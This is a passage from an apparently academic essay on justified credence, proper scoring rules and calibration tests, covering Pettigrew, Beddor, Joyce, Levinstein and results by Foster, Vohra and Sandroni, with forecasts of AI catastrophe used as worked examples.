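### One answer reached by several routes

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *What is justified credence?* that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, once suitably repaired, are in effect the same theory. The repair to Tang's account concerns its second condition. In one example, Persi sees the result of a fair die roll. He tells one listener that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. He tells another listener that it is 2 or 3. Both listeners have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, and both base it only on the fairness of the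 die.

The two listeners have equivalent information, but Tang's theory treats them differently. The second listener passes because the probability of an even number is one half both given that the die is fair and given that the number is 2 or 3. The first fails because one of her grounds is that the number is less than 4, which makes the probability one third. Pettigrew sees no reason to call one credence justified and the other not.

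He replaces Tang's second condition with a distinction that epistemologists already make for beliefs. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the objective probability given the ground the person bases it on, and propositionally justified if it matches the objective probability given the most inclusive ground she has. Both listeners' credences are justified in both ways. The doctor's credence of 0.7 for a patient in severe pain is doxastically but not propositionally justified.

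Pettigrew repairs Dunn's theory by adopting Juan Comesaña's answer to the generality problem, which is to assess the process of forming this particular attitude to this proposition on the ground the person used. Such a process produces only one credence, x. On Dunn's definition, it is perfectly calibrated if the proposition is true in a share x of the actual and nearby cases in which the person has that ground. This share is roughly what Tang means by the objective probability of the proposition given the ground. So the process is calibrated when the credence meets Tang's first condition, and the two theories approve the same credences.

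### Why value the match at all?

Pettigrew does not think either theory explains why justified credences are worth having, a difficulty he calls the connection problem. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who form an opinion on the question, without anyone thinking better of it. A theory therefore has to explain why matching the frequency of truth matters.

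Dunn anticipates a similar challenge. He imagines a juror who will rely on a witness's testimony only if it is justified, and a witness who is 60 percent confident that the attacker had brown hair. The juror needs to know what would make 60 percent confidence justified. The example shows that people do ask whether moderate credences are justified, but it does not explain what they gain from a justified one.

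Saying that calibration is valuable in itself would not help. A person who gives 0.99 to a truth and 0.01 to its negation is slightly miscalibrated, because the frequencies of truth at those credences are 1 and 0. If she gave 0.5 to each, she would be perfectly calibrated, because one of the two is true, but it is hard to believe that these credences would be better.

Pettigrew's answer begins with accuracy. He assumes that a credence in a truth is better the higher it is, and that a credence in a falsehood is better the lower it is. A credence is then justified if no other credence in the same proposition has a notably better expected accuracy, given the person's ground. The objective probability determines the expectation, so the person's own opinion of how accurate she is does not matter. If the objective probability given her ground is p, the algebra that splits the Brier score into calibration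 and refinement also gives the expected score of a credence x:

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, so the expected score is best when x equals p. The same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. Aiming for accuracy therefore leads to the credence that Dunn and Tang recommend, and it supplies the missing reason to want that credence.

This also explains what goes wrong in the bird example. Dunn compared the accuracy of processes that rely on different grounds, whereas Pettigrew compares different credences based on the same ground. Given a red patch, no credence has a better expected score than 0.7, which scores 0.21. Given a blue patch, a credence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.17, but the best possible is 0.0475. So the cardinal credence is justified and the underconfident blue jay credence is not, even though the cardinal credence has the worse score. Dunn's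 example refutes the claim that reliability is simply average accuracy, but not the idea that justified credences are good because of their accuracy.

It also offers a reply to Tang's worry about available processes. For Pettigrew, the available processes are those that start from a ground the person has. Tang considers a similar proposal in a footnote and objects that, if an accuracy theory needs a separate account of which credences fit the evidence, using that account directly would be simpler. Pettigrew needs no separate account, because he derives the fitting credence from expected accuracy.

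The same approach gives a threshold for plain belief. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. A belief whose ground gives it probability p of being true has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.8. Goldman had left the required truth ratio vague, and on Pettigrew's account it depends on how bad a false belief is relative to how good a true one is.

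A skeptic could again ask why anyone who wants actual accuracy should care about expected accuracy. One answer is that the two converge over many independent cases. In the long run, a person who always has the credence with the best expected score will almost certainly be more accurate than someone who responds to the same grounds with clearly different credences. Ramsey's argument about action also relied on repetition. Neither argument guarantees anything about a single case, where a badly formed credence may be closer to the truth.

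### Beddor's average over similar worlds

In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor defines reliability in terms of accuracy. He wants to combine reliabilism with Bayesian epistemology, in which a person starts with initial credences, or priors, and revises them as she learns. Many Bayesians require only that priors be coherent, which means they obey the rules of probability. For example, a person's credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. This requirement permits the priors of Beddor's character Ira, which are coherent but include certainty, before any evidence, that the moon is made of green cheese.

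Beddor also requires priors to be reliable. A credence's reliability is its average accuracy across the possible worlds relevantly similar to the actual one, which may be nearby worlds or worlds where conditions are normal for forming beliefs. The moon is not made of cheese in worlds like ours, so Ira's prior is about as unreliable as possible.

Suppose there are four relevantly similar worlds and it rains in three of them. The average Brier score of a credence x in rain is 0.75(1 − x)² + 0.25x², which equals (x − 0.75)² + 0.1875. The best credence is 0.75, the fraction of the worlds in which it rains.

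Beddor proves that this holds for any finite set of worlds and any strictly proper scoring rule. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the n similar worlds gives each of them 1/n. Her expected score for any set of credences is therefore its average score across the worlds. Because the rule is strictly proper, she expects her own credences to score best, so they also have the best average score. Her credence in any proposition is the fraction of the worlds in which it is true.

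Averaging accuracy over similar worlds thus again favors a credence that matches a hypothetical frequency. But Beddor still has to say how high the average must be. A fixed threshold would face Dunn's objection, since it could approve the underconfident credence in blue jays and reject the well-judged credence in cardinals. Beddor conjectures that the threshold is the best score the person can achieve on the topic, which can be lower for cardinals than for blue jays.

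He assesses later credences by the revision process that produced them. Suppose it rains in half of the similar worlds, and a person who looks out of the window gets the right impression 90 percent of the time, whatever the weather. If she moves to 0.9 when it looks rainy and to 0.1 when it does not, her average Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 if she stays at 0.5 whatever she sees. A process that always gave credence 1 to the truth would score even better, but it is not available to her, because an available process must give the same credences whenever she learns the same thing.

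Beddor shows that if a person starts from the most reliable priors, the most reliable available process is usually conditionalization, the standard Bayesian one. Someone who conditionalizes sets her new credence in a proposition to her old credence in it on the supposition that what she has learned is true. The result requires that she learns only truths and that she also learns what it is she has learned.

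### Do the other theories permit incoherence?

Beddor objects that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all let people have fully justified credences that break Bayesian rules. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a swollen and severely painful finger. He gives 0.7 to a fracture based on the swelling alone, and 0.1 to no fracture based on the swelling and the pain together. Each credence matches how often that outcome occurs given the symptoms it is based on, but the two add up to 0.8 when Bayesian rules require 1.

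Both credences come from processes that are perfectly calibrated on Dunn's definition, and both are doxastically justified on Pettigrew's, so the complaint succeeds against these standards. It is much weaker against Tang's theory and Pettigrew's propositional standard, which both rule out the 0.7 because the doctor has a more inclusive ground that makes the probability 0.9. If the doctor bases both credences on all his evidence and the frequencies come from the same set of cases, credences that exactly match the frequencies must add up to 1, because every finger in the set is either broken or not. But these theories require only an approximate match, so incoherent credences such as 0.9 and 0.12 might still both pass.

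Beddor's own theory still allows some incoherence. In his example, Ina is certain of a proposition that is true in every world but gives its negation a credence of 0.1. Her first credence is perfectly reliable, but her second has a Brier score of 0.01 when 0 was possible, so her credences as a whole are not as reliable as they could be. Beddor proves that the most reliable set of credences is always coherent. But he ties the threshold for justification to the person's abilities, so incoherent priors can still be justified if the person can do no better.

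The theories differ more over the role of ability than over incoherence. A trainee might notice that a patient is in severe pain but not yet be able to take pain into account when judging fractures. On Tang's theory, her credence of 0.7 is unjustified, because she has the more inclusive ground whether or not she can use it. On Beddor's theory, it may be justified if her way of judging is the most reliable one she can use. Tang's objection about the person who cannot reason from "q is false" to "p is false" applies here, since a lack of skill seems a poor reason to call a credence justified. Beddor can reply that the trainee still falls short of the ideal. Which verdict is right depends partly on whether justification is meant to assess how well a person did with the abilities she has or how well her credence fits her evidence.

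### From a justified credence to an expert

A credence can pass all of these tests even if the person who holds it is not an expert. Forecaster A from the earlier example gives 0.1 to each of 100 events, ten of which happen. If that frequency is stable and she has no evidence that separates one event from another, her credences are as well justified as they can be. B's credences are no better justified, but B is the better expert because her grounds let her tell more likely events from less likely ones.

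Dunn thinks an expert would need power as well as reliability. On Tang's theory, two people can have different credences in the same proposition and both be fully justified, because their grounds differ. So a forecaster who gives 10 percent to an AI catastrophe and one who gives 1 percent could both be justified, if such an event has suitable frequencies at all. Someone choosing between them would then need to know which has the better grounds.

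Pettigrew's formula lets us compare grounds. When a person's credence equals p, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), and averaging this over many cases gives the refinement. A doctor who considers only swelling can do no better than 0.21 on average, but a doctor who also considers pain can reach 0.17. More inclusive grounds never worsen the best achievable average. On this approach, an expert has grounds that allow a low score and credences that come close to it. Forecaster C from the earlier example has grounds as good as B's but uses them badly.

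On Beddor's theory, passing the threshold does not make someone an expert either, because a novice faces a lower threshold than a specialist. The specialist differs in her average accuracy, and two people's averages can be compared fairly only on the same questions. Otherwise someone who is underconfident about blue jays could appear a better judge of birds than someone who makes the best possible use of every red patch.

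## What do proper scoring rules show, and does the choice of rule matter for rare events?

Comparing two people's average accuracy requires a scoring rule as well as a shared set of questions. The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. The standard rules all penalize incoherent credences, but they can differ on which of two forecasters is better, and the difference can be large when events are rare.

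### Strict propriety

Let g₁(x) be the score of a credence x if the event happens, and g₀(x) its score if the event does not happen. Someone who has credence p but states x expects a score of

p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x).

The rule is strictly proper if, for every p, this expected score is lowest only at x = p. If other values sometimes tie with p, the rule is merely proper. The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected value, as in Pettigrew's argument, is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest only at x = p.

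The linear score, the unsquared distance that Goldman used, fails the test. Its expected value is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, or p + (1 − 2p)x. This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1. A person with a credence of 0.7 therefore expects to do better by saying 1, and a person with a credence below one half does best to say 0. The forecaster who gives 10 percent to an AI catastrophe expects a linear score of 0.18 if she is honest and 0.10 if she says 0. Forecasters at 1, 10 and 49 percent would all do best to say 0, so a listener could not tell them apart.

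The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence a person gave to what happened, so it is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not. The slope of its expected value is −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero only at x = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. Someone who gives 0 to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), distinguishes two uses of scoring rules. An employer who docks a meteorologist's pay for bad forecasts needs a rule that does not reward misstatement. The incentive to report honestly disappears if nobody will ever score the question. Philosophers use the rules to evaluate the credences a person already has, whether or not she is trying to score well. They object to improper rules because, under such a rule, a person with sensible credences can expect different ones to be more accurate.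 Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under the linear score, a credence of 0 in each color receives a total penalty of 1, while a credence of one third in each receives 4/3, whichever ball is drawn.

Levinstein admits that it is hard to justify strict propriety from the idea of closeness to the truth alone. Ordinary straight-line distance is the square root of a Brier score (the sum of the squared errors), and it is not proper either. Someone with credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.1 in its negation expects to be 0.25 away from the truth by this measure, but only 0.14 away if she moves to 1 and 0.

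### Joyce's argument against incoherence

Accuracy-first epistemology is the attempt to derive the rules of rational credence from the aim of accuracy alone. Its best-known result is James Joyce's 1998 argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. Earlier philosophers had argued that a person with incoherent credences would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Joyce wanted an argument about truth instead of money, and he built on mathematics by Bruno de Finetti. According to *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, de Finetti used both a betting argument and a parallel one based on squared error.

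Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.2 in an AI catastrophe and 0.7 in no catastrophe. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 0.9 instead of 1. A natural fix is to add 0.05 to each. The table gives the total Brier score for the two credences.

| Credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.130 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.130 |
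| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The repaired credences are more accurate by 0.005 in both cases. The gain is tiny, but the forecaster can be sure of it without knowing anything about AI. One set of credences dominates another when it is more accurate whatever happens. Joyce holds that it is irrational to keep dominated credences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) illustrates the result with a square that has the credence in a proposition along the bottom and the credence in its negation up the side. The coherent pairs lie on a diagonal, whose ends represent the proposition being true and its being false. For any point off the diagonal, the nearest point on the diagonal is closer to both ends. In its example, someone with credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails would be more accurate with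 0.55 and 0.45 however the coin lands.

This criticism does not apply to coherent credences. If another set were more accurate in every case, a person with coherent credences would have to expect that set to be more accurate than her own. But under a strictly proper rule, she expects her own to be the most accurate.

The argument does not work with the linear score, which gives the forecaster with credences of 0.2 and 0.7 a score of 1.5 if there is a catastrophe and 0.5 if there is not. The repaired credences get the same scores, and no other coherent pair is better in both cases.

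Joyce conceded in 2009 that some of the conditions he placed on accuracy measures in 1998 were poorly justified and stronger than his argument needed. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved a similar result for proper scoring rules in general, assuming that the total score is a sum of scores for individual propositions. Nielsen and Pruss have since dropped that assumption, as *Necessary and sufficient conditions for domination results for proper scoring rules* recounts, though their theorem still requires the score to change continuously with the credences.

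But the advice an incoherent person receives depends on the rule. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe and 0.7 in no catastrophe. With the Brier score, the coherent forecasts that dominate this pair give catastrophe a probability between about 0.248 and 0.255. With the logarithmic score, the range is about 0.245 to 0.252. A credence of 0.25 is in both ranges, but 0.254 is only in the Brier range. Aaron Bronfman objected that for some incoherent credences there may be no coherent alternative that is better on every acceptable rule, so someone who has not settled on a rule may have no clear reason to change their credences. One reply is that incoherent credences still have a defect that coherent ones lack, even if nobody can say exactly what should replace them.

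### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is a very weak test of expertise. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 1 percent and no catastrophe 99 percent is coherent, and so is one who gives each 50 percent. Each also expects to be more accurate than the other. On the catastrophe question, the 1 percent forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.0099 for herself and 0.25 for her rival. The 50 percent forecaster expects 0.25 for herself and 0.4901 for her rival. Each expects the other to do worse by 0.2401, the square of the gap between their probabilities. Neither forecast dominates the other, because 1 percent scores better if there is no catastrophe this century and 50 percent scores better if there is one.

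Beddor concludes that a person can satisfy every argument from expected accuracy and still be highly unreliable, because the expectation is calculated from her own credences. Accuracy-first epistemologists have tried to justify further requirements on credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* cites accuracy arguments for conditionalizing on new evidence, matching known objective chances, and spreading credence evenly over the possibilities when one has no evidence. Christopher Meacham objects that these arguments rely on different decision principles, which may be incompatible.

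Even if all these arguments succeed, they settle little about AI. Nobody knows the objective chance of a catastrophe, if such a chance exists. Conditionalizing leads people with different starting credences to different conclusions. Spreading credence evenly gives catastrophe a credence of one half if the only possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but much less if we divide "no catastrophe" into several possibilities.

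The programme does explain what it means to expect someone else to be more accurate. Strict propriety allows this expectation as long as you do not yet know what the other person thinks. Levinstein imagines that Alice wants to know whether her team won. She would adopt whatever credence Bob or Carol reported to her, but she knows that Bob will say 0.4 or 0.6 and that Carol will say 0.2 or 0.8. She expects a Brier score of 0.24 from Bob and 0.16 from Carol, so she prefers Carol, as she would under every other strictly proper rule. But the example assumes that Alice trusts them both, and the scoring rule gives her no reason to.

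### When proper rules disagree

Levinstein shows that with slightly different numbers, Alice's preference depends on the scoring rule. Suppose Bob will say 0.25 or 0.75. Carol has a 20 percent chance of having learned the result. If she has, she will say 0 or 1; otherwise she will say 0.5. Alice expects a Brier score of 0.1875 from Bob and 0.2 from Carol, so she prefers Bob. On the logarithmic score, she expects about 0.56 from Bob and 0.55 from Carol, so she prefers Carol.

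For rare events the gap between the rules can be much wider. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1 percent, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at about 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. Both rules rank the 1 percent forecaster higher, as any strictly proper rule must when one forecaster was closer to the truth on a single question, and they differ only in the margin.

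Over many questions, that difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose each person repeats their own forecast on 1,000 questions, and two of the events happen.

| Forecast on every question | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.06 | 19.2 |
| One in a million | 2.00 | 27.6 |

The observed frequency is 0.2 percent. The 1 percent forecast is five times that frequency, and the one-in-a-million forecast is 1/2,000 of it. Yet the one-in-a-million forecaster has the better Brier score, because 0.000001 is closer to 0.002 than 0.01 is. She would still have the better Brier score if five of the events happened, but two are enough to give her the worse logarithmic score.

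### Scoring rules as collections of decisions

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) links scoring rules to decisions in a way that helps explain this disagreement. Levinstein introduces the idea with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Alice loses 4 units if it rains and she has no umbrella, 1 if it rains and she has one, 2 if it is dry and she has one, and nothing if it is dry and she has none. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5. She makes the same choice, and so has the same loss, whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.9.

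Alice loses at least 1 if it rains, whatever she does, so her choice can add only a loss of 3 for going without an umbrella in the rain or 2 for carrying one needlessly. Dividing these by their total gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between two actions works the same way. If the threshold for acting is q, the loss is 1 − q for failing to act when the event happens and q for acting when it does not, with both multiplied by the same factor for the size of the stakes. These losses form a scoring rule for credences. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all credences on the same side of the threshold get the same score.

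Usually a person doesn't know in advance which decisions she will face. She can then average over the thresholds, giving each a weight m(q) that reflects how likely she is to face a decision there and how much would be at stake. The score of a credence x becomes

- g₁(x) = ∫ (1 − q)·m(q) dq, taken over thresholds from x to 1, if the event happens;
- g₀(x) = ∫ q·m(q) dq, taken over thresholds from 0 to x, if it does not.

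If her credence is p, acting on x instead would change her decision only at thresholds between x and p, and she expects every such change to make things worse. So the rule is strictly proper as long as it gives some weight to every range of thresholds.

Schervish proved the converse, that every proper rule has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. The expected score is lowest at x = p, where its slope is zero, so p·g₁′(p) + (1 − p)·g₀′(p) = 0. Rearranging shows that g₀′(p)/p equals −g₁′(p)/(1 − p). Calling this common value m(p) and integrating gives the two formulas above. Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

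A constant weight of 2 across all thresholds gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score, which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, has its greatest weight at one half.

These weights explain the scores of the 1 percent and one-in-a-million forecasters. When the event happens, the two scores differ only because of thresholds between one in a million and 1 percent. With the Brier score, this range covers about a hundredth of the scale and adds only 0.02 to the gap. With the logarithmic score, every tenfold increase in a low threshold adds 2.3, so the four tenfold increases in this range add 9.2.

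### Which thresholds matter for a catastrophe?

Suppose a government is considering emergency food stores that would not make an AI catastrophe any less likely but would reduce the harm. If, for illustration, the stores cost a thousandth of the harm they would prevent, they are worth building at any credence in a catastrophe above 0.1 percent. If they cost a hundredth of that harm, the threshold is 1 percent. At the 0.1 percent threshold, the government should build the stores if the forecast is 1 percent or 10 percent, but not if it is one in a million. The Brier score is a poor measure for a government whose decisions depend on such low thresholds, because it hardly distinguishes 1 percent from one in a million.

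The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between the 10 percent forecaster and the 1 percent forecaster. On the Brier score, an official whose own credence in a catastrophe is 5 percent expects the 1 percent forecaster to be more accurate, because 0.05 is closer to 0.01 than to 0.10. On the logarithmic score, she expects the 10 percent forecaster to do better, with penalties of about 0.215 for the 10 percent forecast and 0.240 for the 1 percent forecast. Given her credence, the lower forecast leads to mistakes at thresholds from 1 to 5 percent and the higher one at thresholds from 5 to 10 percent, and the logarithmic score gives more weight to the lower range.

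Still, the logarithmic score is not automatically the right one for rare events. Levinstein would pay quite a lot for insurance if his credence that his house will burn down in the next year were 1 percent, but not if it were 0.01 percent. One in a million and one in ten million are practically the same to him, but if there is a fire, the logarithmic score separates them as sharply as it separates 1 percent from 10 percent. A government might have reason to care about lower thresholds than a homeowner does, but only if it has a precaution worth taking at those probabilities.

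Levinstein also assumes that neither the action nor the credence affects whether the event happens. Storing food fits this assumption, but delaying a dangerous AI system does not, because the delay is meant to make a catastrophe less likely. To decide whether to delay, a government needs to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the delay, and a single credence in catastrophe, however accurate, does not supply both.

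### Can accuracy alone pick out one rule?

Many accuracy-first philosophers do not want practical decisions to determine the scoring rule, because they value accuracy apart from its uses. In 2009 Joyce proposed excluding any rule under which some coherent set of credences has an alternative that scores at least as well in every case and better in some. He argued that any coherent set of credences could match the objective chances, and that someone who knew only those chances would have to adopt it, so a rule that counted it as defective would be mistaken. Alan Hájek objected that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. Even if Joyce's argument succeeds, his condition permits many rules, and Levinstein reads him as leaning toward the view that the choice among them reflects a person's own epistemic values.

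Pettigrew argued in 2016 that only the Brier score is legitimate. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from the relabeling that separates calibration from refinement. He requires a person's inaccuracy to equal the distance from her credences to the relabeled ones plus the distance from the relabeled ones to the truth. Only the Brier score meets this requirement and his other conditions.

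Critics ask why one should add the two distances rather than combine them in some other way, and they doubt that calibration is always worth having. Someone who gives one third to heads on each of three coin tosses seems to do well when exactly one lands heads. But if she gives one third each to claims about Ghana's capital, Serena Williams's sport and who wrote a novel, it is hard to see why it would be good for her if exactly one were true. Also, every proper scoring rule splits in this way, so the split is a reason to prefer the Brier score only in combination with the other conditions.

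In later work with Williams, Pettigrew requires less, using a condition that comes from Ramsey's remark about toadstools. If a person must give the same credence to every proposition in a set, the most accurate credence should be the proportion of them that are true. The linear score fails this test because, when two of three propositions are true, it gives the best score to a shared credence of 1 instead of 2/3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams and Pettigrew show that a continuous rule that adds up scores for individual propositions passes the test if and only if it is strictly proper. The Brier and logarithmic scores both pass.

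Levinstein holds that any proper rule could be the right one, depending on the decisions a person expects to face, and that she may need different rules for different propositions. He suggests something like the spherical score for rain, because the probability at which people decide to take an umbrella or cancel a picnic is near one half. His view makes the accuracy of a credence depend partly on its uses, and anyone who thinks accuracy is purely epistemic will reject it. But the purely epistemic arguments have not established that credences of 1 percent and one in a million should differ as little in score as they do under the Brier rule. For forecasts of catastrophe, the decisions they inform seem a better basis for choosing a rule than those arguments.

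Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In the earlier example of 100 events, forecaster B loses no more than forecaster A at any threshold, and less at every threshold between 2.5 and 40 percent, so every strictly proper rule ranks B above A. The choice matters for forecasters A and C, because C does better at thresholds between 10 and 40 percent and A does better between 40 and 70 percent. They tie on the Brier score, but C has the better logarithmic score, 0.301 to A's 0.325.

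## Can someone without knowledge pass a calibration test?

Forecaster A, who gave 0.1 to each of 100 events, had a perfect calibration term although she knew only the base rate. By 1998 statisticians and economists had proved that a forecaster who starts out knowing nothing about the events, not even the base rate, can become calibrated in the long run if she learns each outcome before making her next forecast. Researchers later extended this result to many other tests, but they also found some that such a forecaster cannot be sure of passing.

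### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considered a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day and learns each result before the next forecast. She is coherent and conditionalizes on what she learns, so all her forecasts follow from the credences she started with. Dawid proved that she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. For example, if she says 30 percent on infinitely many days, she is certain that the share of those days with rain will approach 30 percent.

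She expects her next forecast to be neither too high nor too low on average, whatever errors she has made before, so she expects her errors to cancel out. The same holds for any other selection of days, such as days after a wet day, provided whoever selects them decides on each day before seeing its weather.

This certainty comes from coherence alone, so it is not evidence of skill. In a published comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is coherent, so she is as certain of her own calibration as the best meteorologist is.

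The theorem also makes it hard for a forecaster to learn from a bad record. Suppose that each day she names a temperature that she thinks the day's maximum has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and that for years the maximum exceeds it on 80 percent of days. Under her starting credences, these results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so they give her no reason to change tomorrow's forecast. If she corrects it anyway, she departs from those credences and is incoherent. Dawid thought that a sensible forecaster should correct it, and the conflict made him less confident in coherence as a universal standard. Kadane replied that nobody could fully state the credences the theorem assumes, because that would require deciding in advance how to respond to every possible discovery.

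### Outcomes that defeat any fixed method

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. He supposed that the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. On the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain then approaches a number different from the forecast.

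*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart 2022) gives a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Each forecast then differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 0.5, so the forecaster's calibration term, which averages the squared differences, is at least 0.25.

Such a sequence exists for every method in which past forecasts and outcomes determine the next forecast. Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but someone who knows nothing about the weather cannot rule out that it will happen to follow this pattern.

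### Calibration by drawing lots

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) found that a forecaster can escape this problem by choosing her forecasts partly at random. In the long run, she can bring her forecasts and the frequencies as close together as she likes, even against an opponent who controls the weather and knows her method and all her past forecasts, as long as he doesn't know the result of today's random draw. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

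Foster and Hart describe what they believe is the simplest method for yes-or-no events. With forecasts in steps of 0.1, it works as follows:

1. The forecaster says each of the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 once, to start a record.
2. Before each later forecast, she compares every number with how often it rained on the days she said it. If a number matches its frequency exactly, she says that number.
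3. If none matches, she finds two neighboring numbers where it has rained too often for the lower one and too rarely for the higher one. There is always such a pair, because rain cannot be too rare for a forecast of 0 or too frequent for a forecast of 1.
4. She picks one of the two at random, giving a lower probability to the number with the larger error. She sets the odds so that the two past errors, weighted by these probabilities, cancel out.

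Suppose she has said 0.3 on ten days, five of them wet, and 0.4 on ten days, three of them wet. The first group had two more wet days than forecast, and the second had one fewer. She therefore says 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3.

| Forecast drawn | Probability | Excess wet days so far | Excess if it rains | Excess if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | +2 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
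| 0.4 | 2/3 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Rain makes her record worse if she drew 0.3 and better if she drew 0.4, and a dry day does the opposite. The squares of the two excesses now sum to 5. Averaged over the draw, that sum will rise to about 5.5 if it rains and 5.3 if it doesn't. If she had said 0.3 without drawing, rain would have raised it to 8.3. Because the increases stay small in either weather, the average distance between her forecasts and the frequencies can be expected to end up at 0.05 or less, and finer steps between possible forecasts allow a smaller distance.

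No step uses information about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record. The method depends on keeping the draw secret. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that an opponent who sees the draw can again keep the forecaster badly calibrated.

Dunn replies that accidental calibration is not reliability. This does not exclude the forecaster, because her long-run calibration is not accidental and would hold in any situation. Tang's theory can exclude her if she ignores dark clouds overhead, because the clouds are part of her grounds.

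### Harder tests

A tester could look for patterns that a plain calibration test misses. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives the example of weather that alternates forever between two dry days and two wet days. Someone who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so checking only those days would show that her forecasts for them are miscalibrated.

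A forecaster without knowledge can still pass such added checks by using a more sophisticated method. According to the survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that one forecasting method eventually passes every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out, whatever the outcomes.

In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considered any test, not only a calibration test, that gives a result after a fixed number of outcomes and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities. He proved that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with the same high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

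His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities that govern the outcomes. If the forecaster knew how the opponent would choose, she could state the true probabilities and would probably pass. This holds even if the opponent chooses at random, because a random choice among sets of probabilities amounts to another set of probabilities, which she could also state. Since she has a good reply to each of the opponent's plans, a minimax theorem for such games implies that she has a single randomized plan that works against all of them. Hart proved the calibration result in a similar way.

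Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests it might be. A random choice among good tests is itself a good test, so Sandroni's theorem applies to it too.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but that these tests must use more than her actual forecasts. She must give the tester her whole theory, including what she would forecast after outcomes that never happen. The tester can then reject the theory for its predictions about events that did not occur. Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that such a test may take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

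### Comparing two forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, avoid the impossibility result by testing two forecasters against each other. Their test compares the probability each forecaster gave to the observed outcomes. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the test will very probably identify her within a fixed number of questions. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that the exception is when the other's forecasts are close to hers, in which case it matters less whom a listener trusts.

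To see why a rival makes a difference, suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the chance of rain is 0.9 or 0.1. A forecaster who can't see the coin can say 0.5 every day and pass a test that doesn't compare her with anyone else, because 0.5 is the correct probability given what she can observe. A rival who sees the coin will say 0.9 or 0.1, and these forecasts will soon give the actual sequence of rainy and dry days a far higher probability than hers do.

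This kind of comparison can work on a short record. Forecasters A and B both have a calibration term of 0, but the outcomes of their 100 questions were about 16,000 times as probable under B's forecasts as under A's.

The guarantee assumes that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, and perhaps nobody knows them for questions about AI. According to the survey, Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that if none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, they can all independently pass with false forecasts. The winner of a comparison may therefore know only a little more than the loser.

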